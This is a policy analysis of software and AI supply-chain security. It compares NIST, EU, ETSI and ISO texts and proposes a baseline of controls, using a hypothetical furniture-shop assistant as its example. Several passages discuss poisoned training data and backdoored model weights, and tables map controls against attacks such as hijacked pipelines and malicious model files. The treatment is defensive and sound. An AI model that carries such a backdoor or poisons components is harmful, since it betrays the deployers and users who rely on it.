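The best evidence that sharing helps comes from PyPI. Malware used to stay there for months, but Socket quotes Fiedler as saying that PyPI now removes it within hours and often minutes. In PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), most responses took up to about eight hours, and in 2025 two-thirds took less than four. Outside reporters contributed to the faster responses, but PyPI also introduced quarantine and improved its reporting system, so the figures don't show how much of the change comes from sharing.

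The number of malicious packages that ReversingLabs found on PyPI also fell by 43% in 2025, from 1,575 to 891. Faster removal may have discouraged attackers. They may also have moved to npm, where ReversingLabs found 90% of that year's malicious packages.

Sharing also depends on a few organisations that submit most of the reports. When GitHub tested its importer, more than half of the new npm reports in OpenSSF's collection each month had come from GitHub. Everyone else can use the records without contributing any, but security companies still have a reason to contribute because a famous discovery is good advertising. That reason is weaker for packages that only a few companies use, so attacks on them may go unreported for longer.

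Much of the delay in issuing warnings is probably the wait for an administrator to open the report. PyPI receives 2,000 reports a year, or between five and six a day, and Socket reports that more than 95% of the cases administrators resolved took them less than a minute each. More reports would therefore not necessarily lead to faster warnings. More administrators in different time zones would shorten the wait. Automatic quarantine after fewer trusted reports would too, but it would occasionally block a harmless package for a few hours.

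## What existing standards require

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to share warnings and whether to follow rules on AI supply chains. The furniture assistant's developer could follow guidance from eight countries' cyber security agencies, several publications by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two EU laws, and standards from the European body ETSI and the international bodies ISO and IEC. Only the EU laws bind private companies directly, and most of the security duties in those laws do not apply yet. The other texts become compulsory only when a contract or a government buyer requires them.

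| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-country guidance | Published, voluntary | Developers and deployers | No formal method |
| NIST's secure development framework and its AI companion | Published, voluntary | Software producers; makers and buyers of generative AI | A statement of their own, if a customer asks |
| NIST's AI security profile | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Any organisation that uses AI | No formal method |
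| NIST's control overlays for AI | In preparation | Developers and deployers | Nothing to comply with yet |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Mainly manufacturers | Technical file, declaration and CE mark |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; agreed start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of high-risk systems | Technical file, declaration and CE mark |
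| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Developers, deployers and those who control the data | Their own or an outside assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, voluntary | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | A certificate from an outside auditor |

### Guidance from eight countries

The March 2026 guidance expanded an earlier version. The additions listed by NCSC-NZ and its partners include isolating outside data until it has been tested, and testing whether a model behaves as expected. Organisations choose measures according to their own risks.

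For software packages, NCSC-NZ recommends the same checks as for any other program, such as hashes, signatures, malware scans and a bill of materials. For models, it recommends file formats that can't run code and a register of the exact versions the organisation has tested and approved. It also says supplier contracts should cover security, and could give the customer audit rights or restrict the use of the customer's data for training.

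The guidance also gives buyers a question to ask about each risk. For example, the furniture shop could ask the developer, "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" The guidance suggests measures that would make a good answer but sets no minimum, so the shop has to judge the reply itself.

### NIST's framework, profile and overlays

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, lists good practices for software producers. Producers should check that outside components meet their security requirements, and keep checking throughout the components' use. They should also keep a record of where every component in a release came from. NIST published version 1.1 in 2022 and a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025.

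A companion from July 2024, SP 800-218A, adapts the framework to generative AI. It recommends that companies verify the integrity, origin and security of other people's models, datasets, configuration settings and adapters, then scan and test them before use. It also recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. It addresses model producers, system producers and buyers separately. In the furniture example, Larch Chat's makers are the model producer, the software company is the system producer and the shop is the buyer.

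The AI security profile is broader and less finished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, took the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and proposed a priority from 1 to 3 for each, with 1 the most urgent. For securing AI systems, monitoring a supplier's risks throughout the relationship gets a 1, and checking that software is authentic and intact before buying or using it gets a 2. The draft advises that standard cyber security practices apply to both, so it helps a company set priorities more than choose specific measures.

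The draft is more specific about data and recovery. A company should give the origin of its data as much weight as that of its software and hardware. It should also log every change to a model, its training data and its settings, because even a small change can have effects nobody can predict without testing. After an incident, the team may need to restore an earlier version of the model, and perhaps of the dataset, as well as the old code.

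National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) adds that NIST wants inventories to include agents, keys and the permissions of built-in AI features. Such an inventory would cover more than an ordinary bill of materials and would help a team work out which credentials to replace after an attack.

The comment period for the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the comments as under review. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the profile as a benchmark even though it isn't binding. A company that ignores it might therefore have to justify that decision after a breach. However, redesigning a security programme around a preliminary draft would be premature.

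The control overlays should eventually be more practical. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, which cover AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project's name changed in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching for NIST's work may need both terms.

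NIST originally aimed to publish a draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 budget year, which began in October 2025. So far it has produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). The furniture assistant would need the overlays for assistants and single agents, and NIST has not published a draft of either. Organisations will be able to choose how much of the finished overlays to use.

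### Selling to the US government

Until January 2026, US government agencies had to obtain a common form from many software producers, in which the producers declared that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's framework. The White House budget office ended this requirement on 23 January, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) reports. The government had already dropped a plan to write the form into its general purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

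Vought (2026), the budget office's director, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" in the memo *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and said it had neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and set security requirements that match its risks. It may use the old form, NIST's framework or neither. It may also require in contracts that vendors provide a current bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, Vought says the agency should ask in the contract for a list of what is running on the live system. The memo cites a draft of CISA's guidance on bills of materials, which CISA has since finished, as Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*.

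A supplier whose customers ask for little now has less paperwork, but one that sells to ten agencies could face ten different sets of questions instead of the single form it used to fill in. That form was weak evidence, because the producer assessed itself.

Two further changes were still proposals in the summer. On 23 June the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed consolidating its supply-chain requirements in Part 40 of the rulebook. *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) explains that agencies would have to share relevant information about supply-chain risks. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the new part would also contain existing bans on products such as TikTok and certain foreign drones. Those bans depend on who made a product, so they would not stop a hijacked release of a permitted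 package. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* notes that contractors would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" but would not need an audit.

The other proposal comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general and defined "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The 17 June version is narrower and covers language models that process government data. It was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

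Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause's requirements would extend far down the supply chain, to developers, operators and service providers that have no contract with the government. If the furniture assistant's developer sold a version to an agency, it would have to get the company behind its hosted model to accept the terms, and a small customer may have little power to insist on that.

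### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are sold in the EU, wherever the company selling them is based. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer. If the furniture assistant's developer sells the assistant to an EU shop that runs it on its own server, the developer is the manufacturer and the shop is only a user. A service that runs entirely on the developer's servers generally falls outside the Act.

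From 11 December 2027, the developer will have to assess the product's security risks, release it without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It must also take due care when it uses third-party components, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in one, it has to tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes. It also needs a bill of materials, but this has to cover only the top-level dependencies. The furniture assistant's list could include ticketflow and leave out httplark, the package ticketflow brought in. A developer who follows CISA's guidance and lists dependencies at every depth would have a more useful list than the Act requires.

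Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, while some categories, such as certain security products, need an outside assessment. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's duties for open-source software depend on how people earn money from it. Volunteers who publish a package without selling it have no duties. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use is a "steward". It has lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and the authorities can't fine it. A company that sells a product based on open-source code is an ordinary manufacturer. Hosting software on a public registry does not by itself count as selling it, so PyPI isn't responsible for every package it hosts. The developer of the furniture assistant is responsible for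 httplark in its product, even though httplark's volunteer maintainer has no obligations to the developer.

The Act is less clear about models, because it defines software as computer code and doesn't mention model weights. Manufacturers have to assess the models inside their products, but it is harder to tell how the Act would treat a company that sold only a file of weights.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

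Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change how they behave. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. It doesn't specify which tests or defences are good enough.

High-risk systems include many that companies use to choose job applicants or assess people's credit, as well as safety components in some regulated products. An assistant that answers questions about sofas and issues small refunds is not normally high-risk. If its developer adapted it to screen job applicants, the requirements for high-risk systems would probably apply.

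The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the developer. The provider has to describe in its technical file any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how it used or changed them. It must also have written agreements with suppliers that give it the information and access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt from these agreements, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system while it runs.

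The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

A company covered by both the EU's AI Act and its Cyber Resilience Act can avoid some duplication. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this, authorities treat it as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The developer's risk assessment must still cover threats specific to AI, such as poisoning.

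### ETSI and ISO/IEC

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard from December 2025 that sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a UK government code of practice. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it places substantial requirements on deployers. A deployer that wants to use a poorly documented model has to write down why, assess the risks and add protections. Developers and deployers should also repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use, instead of relying on its makers' results.

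The ETSI standard calls for developers to publish hashes of their model files so that others can check the files. When training data comes from public sources, developers have to record where they got it and how they used it, because someone may discover only later that it was poisoned. These records would help users of a model like Larch, whose training data the furniture company could only list as unknown. Following the standard doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing separate standards for that.

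ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. An outside auditor can certify the organisation after checking, for example, that it has a process for dealing with suppliers and records where its data came from. The certificate covers how the organisation works, so it doesn't show that anyone has tested a particular model for tampering. ISO/IEC 18974 covers how a company keeps a bill of materials for its open-source software and responds to known flaws, and companies can declare their own compliance. ISO and IEC have been working on guidance about security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090.

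### One control: where a model came from

Before the furniture assistant's developer uses Larch Chat, it should check that the files really come from the publisher. The published texts all bear on this check, but they ask for different things:

| Text | What it asks for | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-country guidance | Check the model's integrity and register approved versions | A hash or signature check, and an entry in the register |
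| NIST's AI companion | Verify the integrity, origin and security of an acquired model before use | No set format; a signature, a provenance record and test results would fit |
| NIST's AI security profile (draft) | Assess whether software is authentic and intact before buying or using it | No set format |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Take due care with third-party components | An account of the checks in the technical file |
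| AI Act, Article 15 | Take appropriate measures against model poisoning | An account of the model's source and the measures in the technical file |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Check the supply chain, repeat evaluations and justify the use of poorly documented models | Hashes, test results and any written justification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Have a process for choosing and managing suppliers | The written process, and records that staff follow it |

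A matching hash might satisfy the requirement in the first row, but it does little to satisfy Article 15, which is about the model's behaviour, because neither a hash nor a signature can reveal a backdoor. NCSC-NZ notes that researchers are still developing methods to trace every change to a dataset, which could reveal poisoned data earlier.

The developer can do the technical work once and save the results. Most of the repeated work comes afterwards, because each reviewer wants the results in a different form. An EU authority would look for them in the product's technical file, as part of a risk assessment. An ISO auditor would want the general procedure and a sample of cases showing that staff follow it, and a US agency may have its own questionnaire.

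Suppose the checks take six hours, and writing them up for one reader takes two. For an EU technical file, an ISO auditor and three US agencies, the total is

6 + 5 × 2 = 16 hours

so ten of the 16 hours go on paperwork. The numbers are invented, but the developer would have to repeat much of the work for each new version of the model.

Some of the extra work is much more useful than describing the same signature check in five formats. ETSI's repeated evaluations could reveal a problem that a signature can't, and an auditor who asks for past cases may find that staff stopped checking signatures months ago.

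### A second control: reporting deadlines

The texts differ more on when a company has to report a problem.

| Text | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | First warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available (flaws) or one month after the fuller notice (incidents) | A national response team and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA |
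| AI Act | A serious incident with a high-risk system, such as serious harm to someone's health | Usually 15 days; 10 after a death, and 2 for the most widespread cases | A national authority |
| US purchasing rules, Part 40 (proposed) | Certain findings under the supply-chain rules | 72 hours from discovery | The US government |
| Eight-country guidance | A flaw or incident at a supplier | "Upon discovery" | The customer |

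NIST's framework and profile, the ETSI standard and ISO/IEC 42001 set no deadline in hours.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties also cover products that went on sale before the duties took effect, so they apply to the furniture assistant even if it is an older product. An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. If a release of the assistant included the malicious httplark, the developer would very likely have to report the incident.

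Suppose the developer learns this at 09:00 on a Monday. Its first warning is due by 09:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notice by 09:00 on Thursday. If the thief also copied customers' addresses, the EU's data protection law normally gives the shop 72 hours from when it finds out to tell a different authority. Both reports would describe the same attack, but one would cover the product and the other the people whose data the thief took. The rules on serious incidents that accompany Article 15 would not apply, because the assistant isn't high-risk.

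These deadlines are too long to prevent the first misuse of stolen keys, which began within hours in the October attack on LiteLLM. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but it doesn't set a number of hours for doing so. For the shop, that message is more urgent than the report to the authorities. The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later deadlines.

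### What no text covers

None of these texts requires companies to wait before installing new package versions or to block install scripts. A company could argue that due care includes both measures, but it could pass an audit without either.

These texts also place few duties on the public sites that distribute packages and models. None requires PyPI or Hugging Face to remove a malicious upload within a set time, or to compare a package with its source code before people can install it. PyPI's small staff could struggle to meet strict duties, so the omission may be partly deliberate.

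No text specifies how far back a company must trace a model's origins, so the developer could check Larch Chat and never look into Larch. No text sets a pass mark for backdoor tests either. Those tests are so unreliable that a fixed pass mark might give companies false confidence.

Existing standards cover agent add-ons the least. General software rules apply to a skill's code, but none of the texts explains how to review its plain-language instructions or what to do when a tool server changes the descriptions of its tools. NIST's planned overlays for agents could fill part of this gap.

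The texts also don't give companies a settled way to respond to a poisoned model. In November 2026, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST plans to adapt its main incident guide to AI and write related guidance on training data, models, agents and the AI supply chain. NIST also wants to examine what technical evidence organisations should share after an AI incident. Until it publishes that guidance, a developer who finds a backdoor in Larch has to decide alone what to put in a warning and how much proof to include.

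## Which attacks a unified standard would stop

A unified standard could save the furniture assistant's developer from describing the same signature check five times, but reducing paperwork doesn't stop attacks. People use "unified" to mean three different things. One is a single text that replaces all the others. Another is mutual recognition, where each authority keeps its own text but accepts evidence that a company prepared for another authority. The third is shared technical formats, which let one company's tools read another's records whatever the law requires.

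A single common text would be the hardest to get. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and the US government dropped its common security form in January 2026. Mutual recognition is more realistic. In the earlier example, the checks took six hours, and writing them up for five readers took another ten. If all five accepted the same write-up, the total would fall from 16 hours to eight. The checks would stay the same, so they would catch no additional attacks.

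Shared formats do more against attacks because programs can act on them without anyone reading a report. Even a simple waiting period has no shared format. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists much the same setting as `min-release-age` in Deno, `minimum-release-age` in pnpm, `-Zmin-publish-age` in Cargo and `cooldown` in Dependabot. Such differences make mistakes more likely. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had no waiting period because it had written `default: 4` where Dependabot expects `default-days: 4`. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for unrecognised settings.

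### A short baseline

The baseline below combines seven measures, most of which already exist somewhere.

| Control | Minimum requirement | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Common identifiers | One machine-readable name and a hash for every package version, model and skill; models also name their parent | Registries and hubs |
| Signed provenance | A signed record of source and build, which installers compare with the expected source | Build services, registries and installers |
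| Safe model formats | No pickle files or custom code unless the user allows them | Hubs and loading libraries |
| Waiting period | Three days for new versions, except fixes for published flaws | Installers and update bots |
| Short-lived publishing identities | No stored publishing tokens | Registries and hubs |
| Bill of materials | A list of all dependencies, models, datasets and add-ons for each release | Developers |
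| Reporting | A first warning within 24 hours, in one format, to users, the registry and one authority | Developers |

The three-day figure comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. Half were online for about three hours or less. A strictly enforced one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a week would, because the longest known case lasted two and a half days. The other release's removal time is unknown. These were well-documented attacks, and quieter ones may last longer.

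### The controls against six kinds of attack

In the tables below, "stops" means the usual form of the attack fails. "Shortens" means it still works, but for less time or against fewer victims. Both tables assume everyone applies each control properly. The first table covers the four controls that can work before a component runs.

| Attack | Signed provenance | Safe model formats | Waiting period | Short-lived identities |
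|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike package | Does nothing: attackers can sign their own packages | Does nothing: it isn't a model | Shortens: some stay up for months | Does nothing: attackers use their own accounts |
| Stolen publishing rights | Stops: the release lacks the expected source | Does nothing: packages contain code anyway | Stops: registries usually remove the release in time | Stops token theft: a stolen account still works |
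| Hijacked build pipeline | Usually does nothing: the record is genuine | Does nothing: packages contain code anyway | Stops, unless the malware stays hidden for longer | Does nothing: the malware uses the pipeline's identity |
| Malicious model file | Stops swapped files: strangers can still sign new ones | Stops: the file can't contain commands | Shortens: scanners miss some for longer | Does nothing: attackers can use their own accounts |
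| Backdoored weights | Does nothing: a true record can describe a poisoned model | Does nothing: the harm is in the numbers | Does nothing: tests rarely find a backdoor in days | Does nothing: poison can enter through public data |
| Malicious skill | Does nothing: it shows the author, not the intent | Does nothing: the harm can be in plain text | Does nothing for those that stay up for weeks | Does nothing: attackers use their own accounts |

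The other three controls help people respond once someone has discovered the attack.

| Attack | Common identifiers | Bill of materials | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike package | Shortens: gives one exact name to search for | Shortens: shows which systems include it | Shortens: victims replace their keys sooner |
| Stolen publishing rights | Shortens: separates bad versions from good ones | Shortens: finds indirect users | Shortens: users stop installing it sooner |
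| Hijacked build pipeline | Shortens: separates bad versions from good ones | Shortens: finds indirect users | Shortens: warns projects further down the chain |
| Malicious model file | Shortens: a hash finds renamed copies | Shortens: shows which systems load it | Shortens: the hub can search for copies |
| Backdoored weights | Shortens: links models to their parents | Shortens, if it lists parent models | Shortens, once someone can show the backdoor exists |
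| Malicious skill | Shortens: other hubs can recognise the same skill | Shortens, if it lists add-ons | Shortens: hubs can remove copies sooner |

The baseline works best against stolen publishing rights, but even there, short-lived identities alone would not be enough. The attacker had only a publishing token in six of the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, but had the maintainer's registry account in the other six.

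A three-day wait before installing new versions would have kept out both Tensorlake's malicious release, which researchers spotted within minutes, and LiteLLM's October release, which PyPI froze in under two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that a waiting period does little against a compromised build system, but that is true only of patient attackers, such as those behind SolarWinds.

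### Hijacked pipelines with valid provenance

Attacks like the one on TanStack are not rare. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

Several reports said TanStack's packages had valid Build 3 records, but according to SLSA (2026), npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. The baseline should therefore require Build 3 for important packages, and an independent party should test the build services.

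The one visible warning sign was that both runs that published TanStack's malicious packages ended in failure. SLSA estimates that an alert for runs that publish packages but fail would have detected the attack within minutes. A future attacker could avoid triggering that alert by letting the run finish normally.

npm's staged publishing is harder to get around. Nesbitt (2026) explains in a survey of registry logins that, since May 2026, a pipeline can upload a release to a holding area. Nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. If TanStack had required this, its maintainers would have received requests to approve 84 releases they hadn't started. An attacker could still hide code in a release that the maintainers did start, because they would be expecting that request.

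Independent rebuilding from the same source, on a separate machine, can catch some of these attacks too. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages. For npm packages without provenance, the rebuild finished in 50.9% of cases, and 52.9% of the finished rebuilds matched, ignoring differences that don't affect the code. The share that passed both steps was

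0.509 × 0.529 ≈ 27%

Of the npm packages with provenance, 53% could be reproduced, so a registry that rejected every package it couldn't reproduce would reject nearly half of even these better-documented packages.

Better records would help reduce mismatches. In a closer study of packages with provenance, 61% of the causes of mismatches were different versions of build tools, files generated by the release process, and changes that process made to the source. A common provenance format could record all three. Until one does, rebuilding is more practical as a check on a few hundred critical packages than as a rule for everyone.

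### Backdoored weights

Nothing in the baseline can show that a model has no backdoor, and adding a compulsory test would not solve this because current tests are too unreliable.

A standard can help people trace a known backdoor. Suppose researchers find one in the model Larch, and the makers of each derived model record its parent with probability p. A search from Larch can reach a model k steps away only if all k links were recorded, which has probability pᵏ.

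| Steps from Larch | Half of makers record the parent | 95% record the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 86% |

Model hubs could raise p by refusing uploads that leave the field empty. An attacker would lie, but many people who fine-tune a poisoned model don't know it is poisoned and have no reason to hide where it came from. This is probably the easiest improvement to make against backdoors, though it still depends on somebody finding the first poisoned model.

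Limits such as the furniture assistant's refund cap aren't in the baseline, because the right limit is different for every system. A standard could instead require each deployer to write down what the system may do without a person's approval and to enforce those limits in software.

### Whether standards change what people do

Optional standards often have no effect because people ignore them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people signed their files across registries, including Maven Central, the main registry for Java, which requires signatures. The study found no effect on signing from the 2021 US executive order on software security, new standards including SLSA, or well-known attacks such as SolarWinds. Changes by the registries did have an effect. In 2018, the share of signed files on PyPI fell when it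 removed parts of its website that encouraged signing.

The table sets their results beside more recent figures.

| Practice | Where | Rule | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing files, 2023 | Maven Central | Required | 97.1% |
| Signing files, 2023 | Docker Hub | Optional | 1.0% |
| Signing changes to models, 2023 | Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% |
| Waiting period, April 2026 | Popular projects that use Dependabot | Optional | 9.2% |
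| Provenance for the latest release, 2026 | Four package registries | Optional | 2.0% to 6.6% |
| Second login factor, by April 2024 | GitHub users selected through 2023 | Required | 95% |

Requiring signatures doesn't guarantee that they are valid. Only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures from 2023 were valid, and the rest failed mostly because of expired or missing keys. Docker Hub had few signatures, but its own tool created them and all were valid. A registry that wants valid signatures should therefore require signing and provide a tool for it.

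The low figures for provenance come from Solarin and colleagues and include many packages that nobody has updated for years. Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. On PyPI, uploads through trusted publishing with the standard tool have included signed records by default since 2024. *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, the announcement of the feature, reported that 20 of the top 360 packages had these records at the time. Santos-Grueiro found them for 40% of PyPI packages sampled in 2026, although the samples favour packages with frequent releases.

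These records are useful only if installers check them. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install. Fourteen of those failures came from one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks. The attackers could have got 13 of those 17 past the rule by adding a genuine record from their own repository, because the rule checks what kind of evidence exists but not which repository the evidence names. The baseline therefore has installers compare the source.

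Registries have made more progress with second login factors, though their rules differ widely. Nesbitt reports that PyPI has required one from every user since January 2024 and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, since 2022. RubyGems requires one only from owners of packages with more than 180 million downloads. Maven Central has strict rules on signatures but no second factor for its own login. High enrolment doesn't show how many thefts these rules prevented, and a second factor didn't protect TanStack.

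Bills of materials have a weaker record. The 2021 US order required them from federal suppliers, so most open-source projects were free to ignore it. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites earlier research that found only 46% of projects with a tool for making these lists published them. A shared format doesn't ensure accurate contents either. Wang and colleagues also found that the generators they tested often failed to follow the standards they were built for.

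### Rules for thousands of deployers, or defaults from a few tools

Most of the baseline could reach users as default settings in tools they already have. To use invented numbers, if a law told 10,000 companies to set a three-day waiting period and 70% did it correctly, 3,000 would remain exposed. If the companies' installers had the wait switched on by default and 5% turned it off, 500 would be exposed. Similarly, few popular projects set a wait in Dependabot while it was optional. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) then announced in July that a three-day wait would apply to everyone without configuration.

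Even the projects that chose a waiting period often needed prompting. Tanaka and colleagues identified 75 that chose one purely for security, and 43 of them were responding to a warning from a security tool.

Tool makers have also moved faster than lawmakers. According to Nesbitt, Deno, npm, Yarn and several other tools added waiting-period settings between May and early September 2026. NuGet cut the lifetime of its publishing keys from 365 days to 30, and npm began scanning packages for malware when maintainers publish them. The main duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act don't start until December 2027.

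Registry operators don't know which keys were on the furniture company's build machine or how large a refund the shop can afford to lose, so deployers still have to keep their own component lists, replace stolen credentials and limit their agents. A law is better suited than defaults to imposing these duties, because a company that neglects them can harm its customers.

Relying on defaults also gives a lot of responsibility to a few organisations, some of them small. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing on PyPI, whose only full-time safety employee also handles malware reports. Governments that expect registries to do more of this work should probably help pay for it.

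### Arguments for and against unification

Steve Lipner, who directs the software industry group SAFECode, defends the common form that the US government dropped. A supplier could complete it once and submit it to every federal agency, and he says his group didn't find it "especially burdensome". If each agency now writes its own requirements, answering each set will take time that suppliers could have used to make software safer. Agencies would also need scarce experts to write the questions. SAFECode mainly complained that the form covered too little of NIST's framework.

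The furniture shop would benefit for the same reason. It could ask the developer to meet a known baseline instead of writing its own questions and judging the answers. Sharing results could also save work. SLSA describes how a trusted checker can verify a package's records once and issue a signed summary that other users accept.

The White House disagrees. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes its budget office as saying the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the office also rejected a "universal, one-size-fits-all method". The old form relied on suppliers' own word, but using several different forms would not change that. A baseline that software can check automatically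 would answer the objection better than one form or many.

Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. A 2021 rule on signing Python packages would probably have required PGP, the system PyPI supported at the time. PyPI removed PGP signatures in May 2023 and introduced a replacement in 2024. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that fewer than half of the PGP signatures from 2023 were valid. Laws should therefore specify the required result, such as proof of where a release came from, and leave the format to a technical standard that its editors can revise every year.

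Volunteers have reason to worry about new duties. In 2022 PyPI announced that owners of its most-downloaded packages would have to turn on a second login factor or lose the right to publish new releases, a plan that *Yes, I have opinions on your open source contributions* discusses. TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* reports that some developers saw compulsory two-factor logins and package signing as a threat to productivity. PyPI gave out 4,000 hardware keys to ease the change and later extended the rule to everyone. Users still create many new projects there, so the rule doesn't seem to have deterred many newcomers, but the number of new projects doesn't show how many experienced maintainers left.

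Strict provenance rules could be a heavier burden. In April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, a popular npm package, manually published a security fix for an older version. pnpm's optional rule blocked it, so they had to release it again through their pipeline five days later. A registry that requires provenance should offer a pipeline that a lone maintainer can set up in a few minutes, and a separate route for urgent fixes.

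The objection that is hardest to answer is that everyone who follows the same standard may miss the same attacks. Suppose a standard requires one scanner, which misses 20% of malicious models. Each of those models would pass unnoticed at every company. If companies used three scanners that each missed a different, unrelated 20%, all three would miss only

0.2³ = 0.8%

and the first company to notice could warn the rest. Real scanners share weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller. But it is a good reason for a standard to require scanning without naming a product.

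Shared build services create a similar risk. According to SLSA, developers can reach Build 3 on GitHub by using a common release workflow instead of writing their own. That removes many individual mistakes, but whoever controls the workflow could affect every project that uses it. Rebuilding packages independently on a different service would reduce this risk, at least for packages that others can already reproduce.
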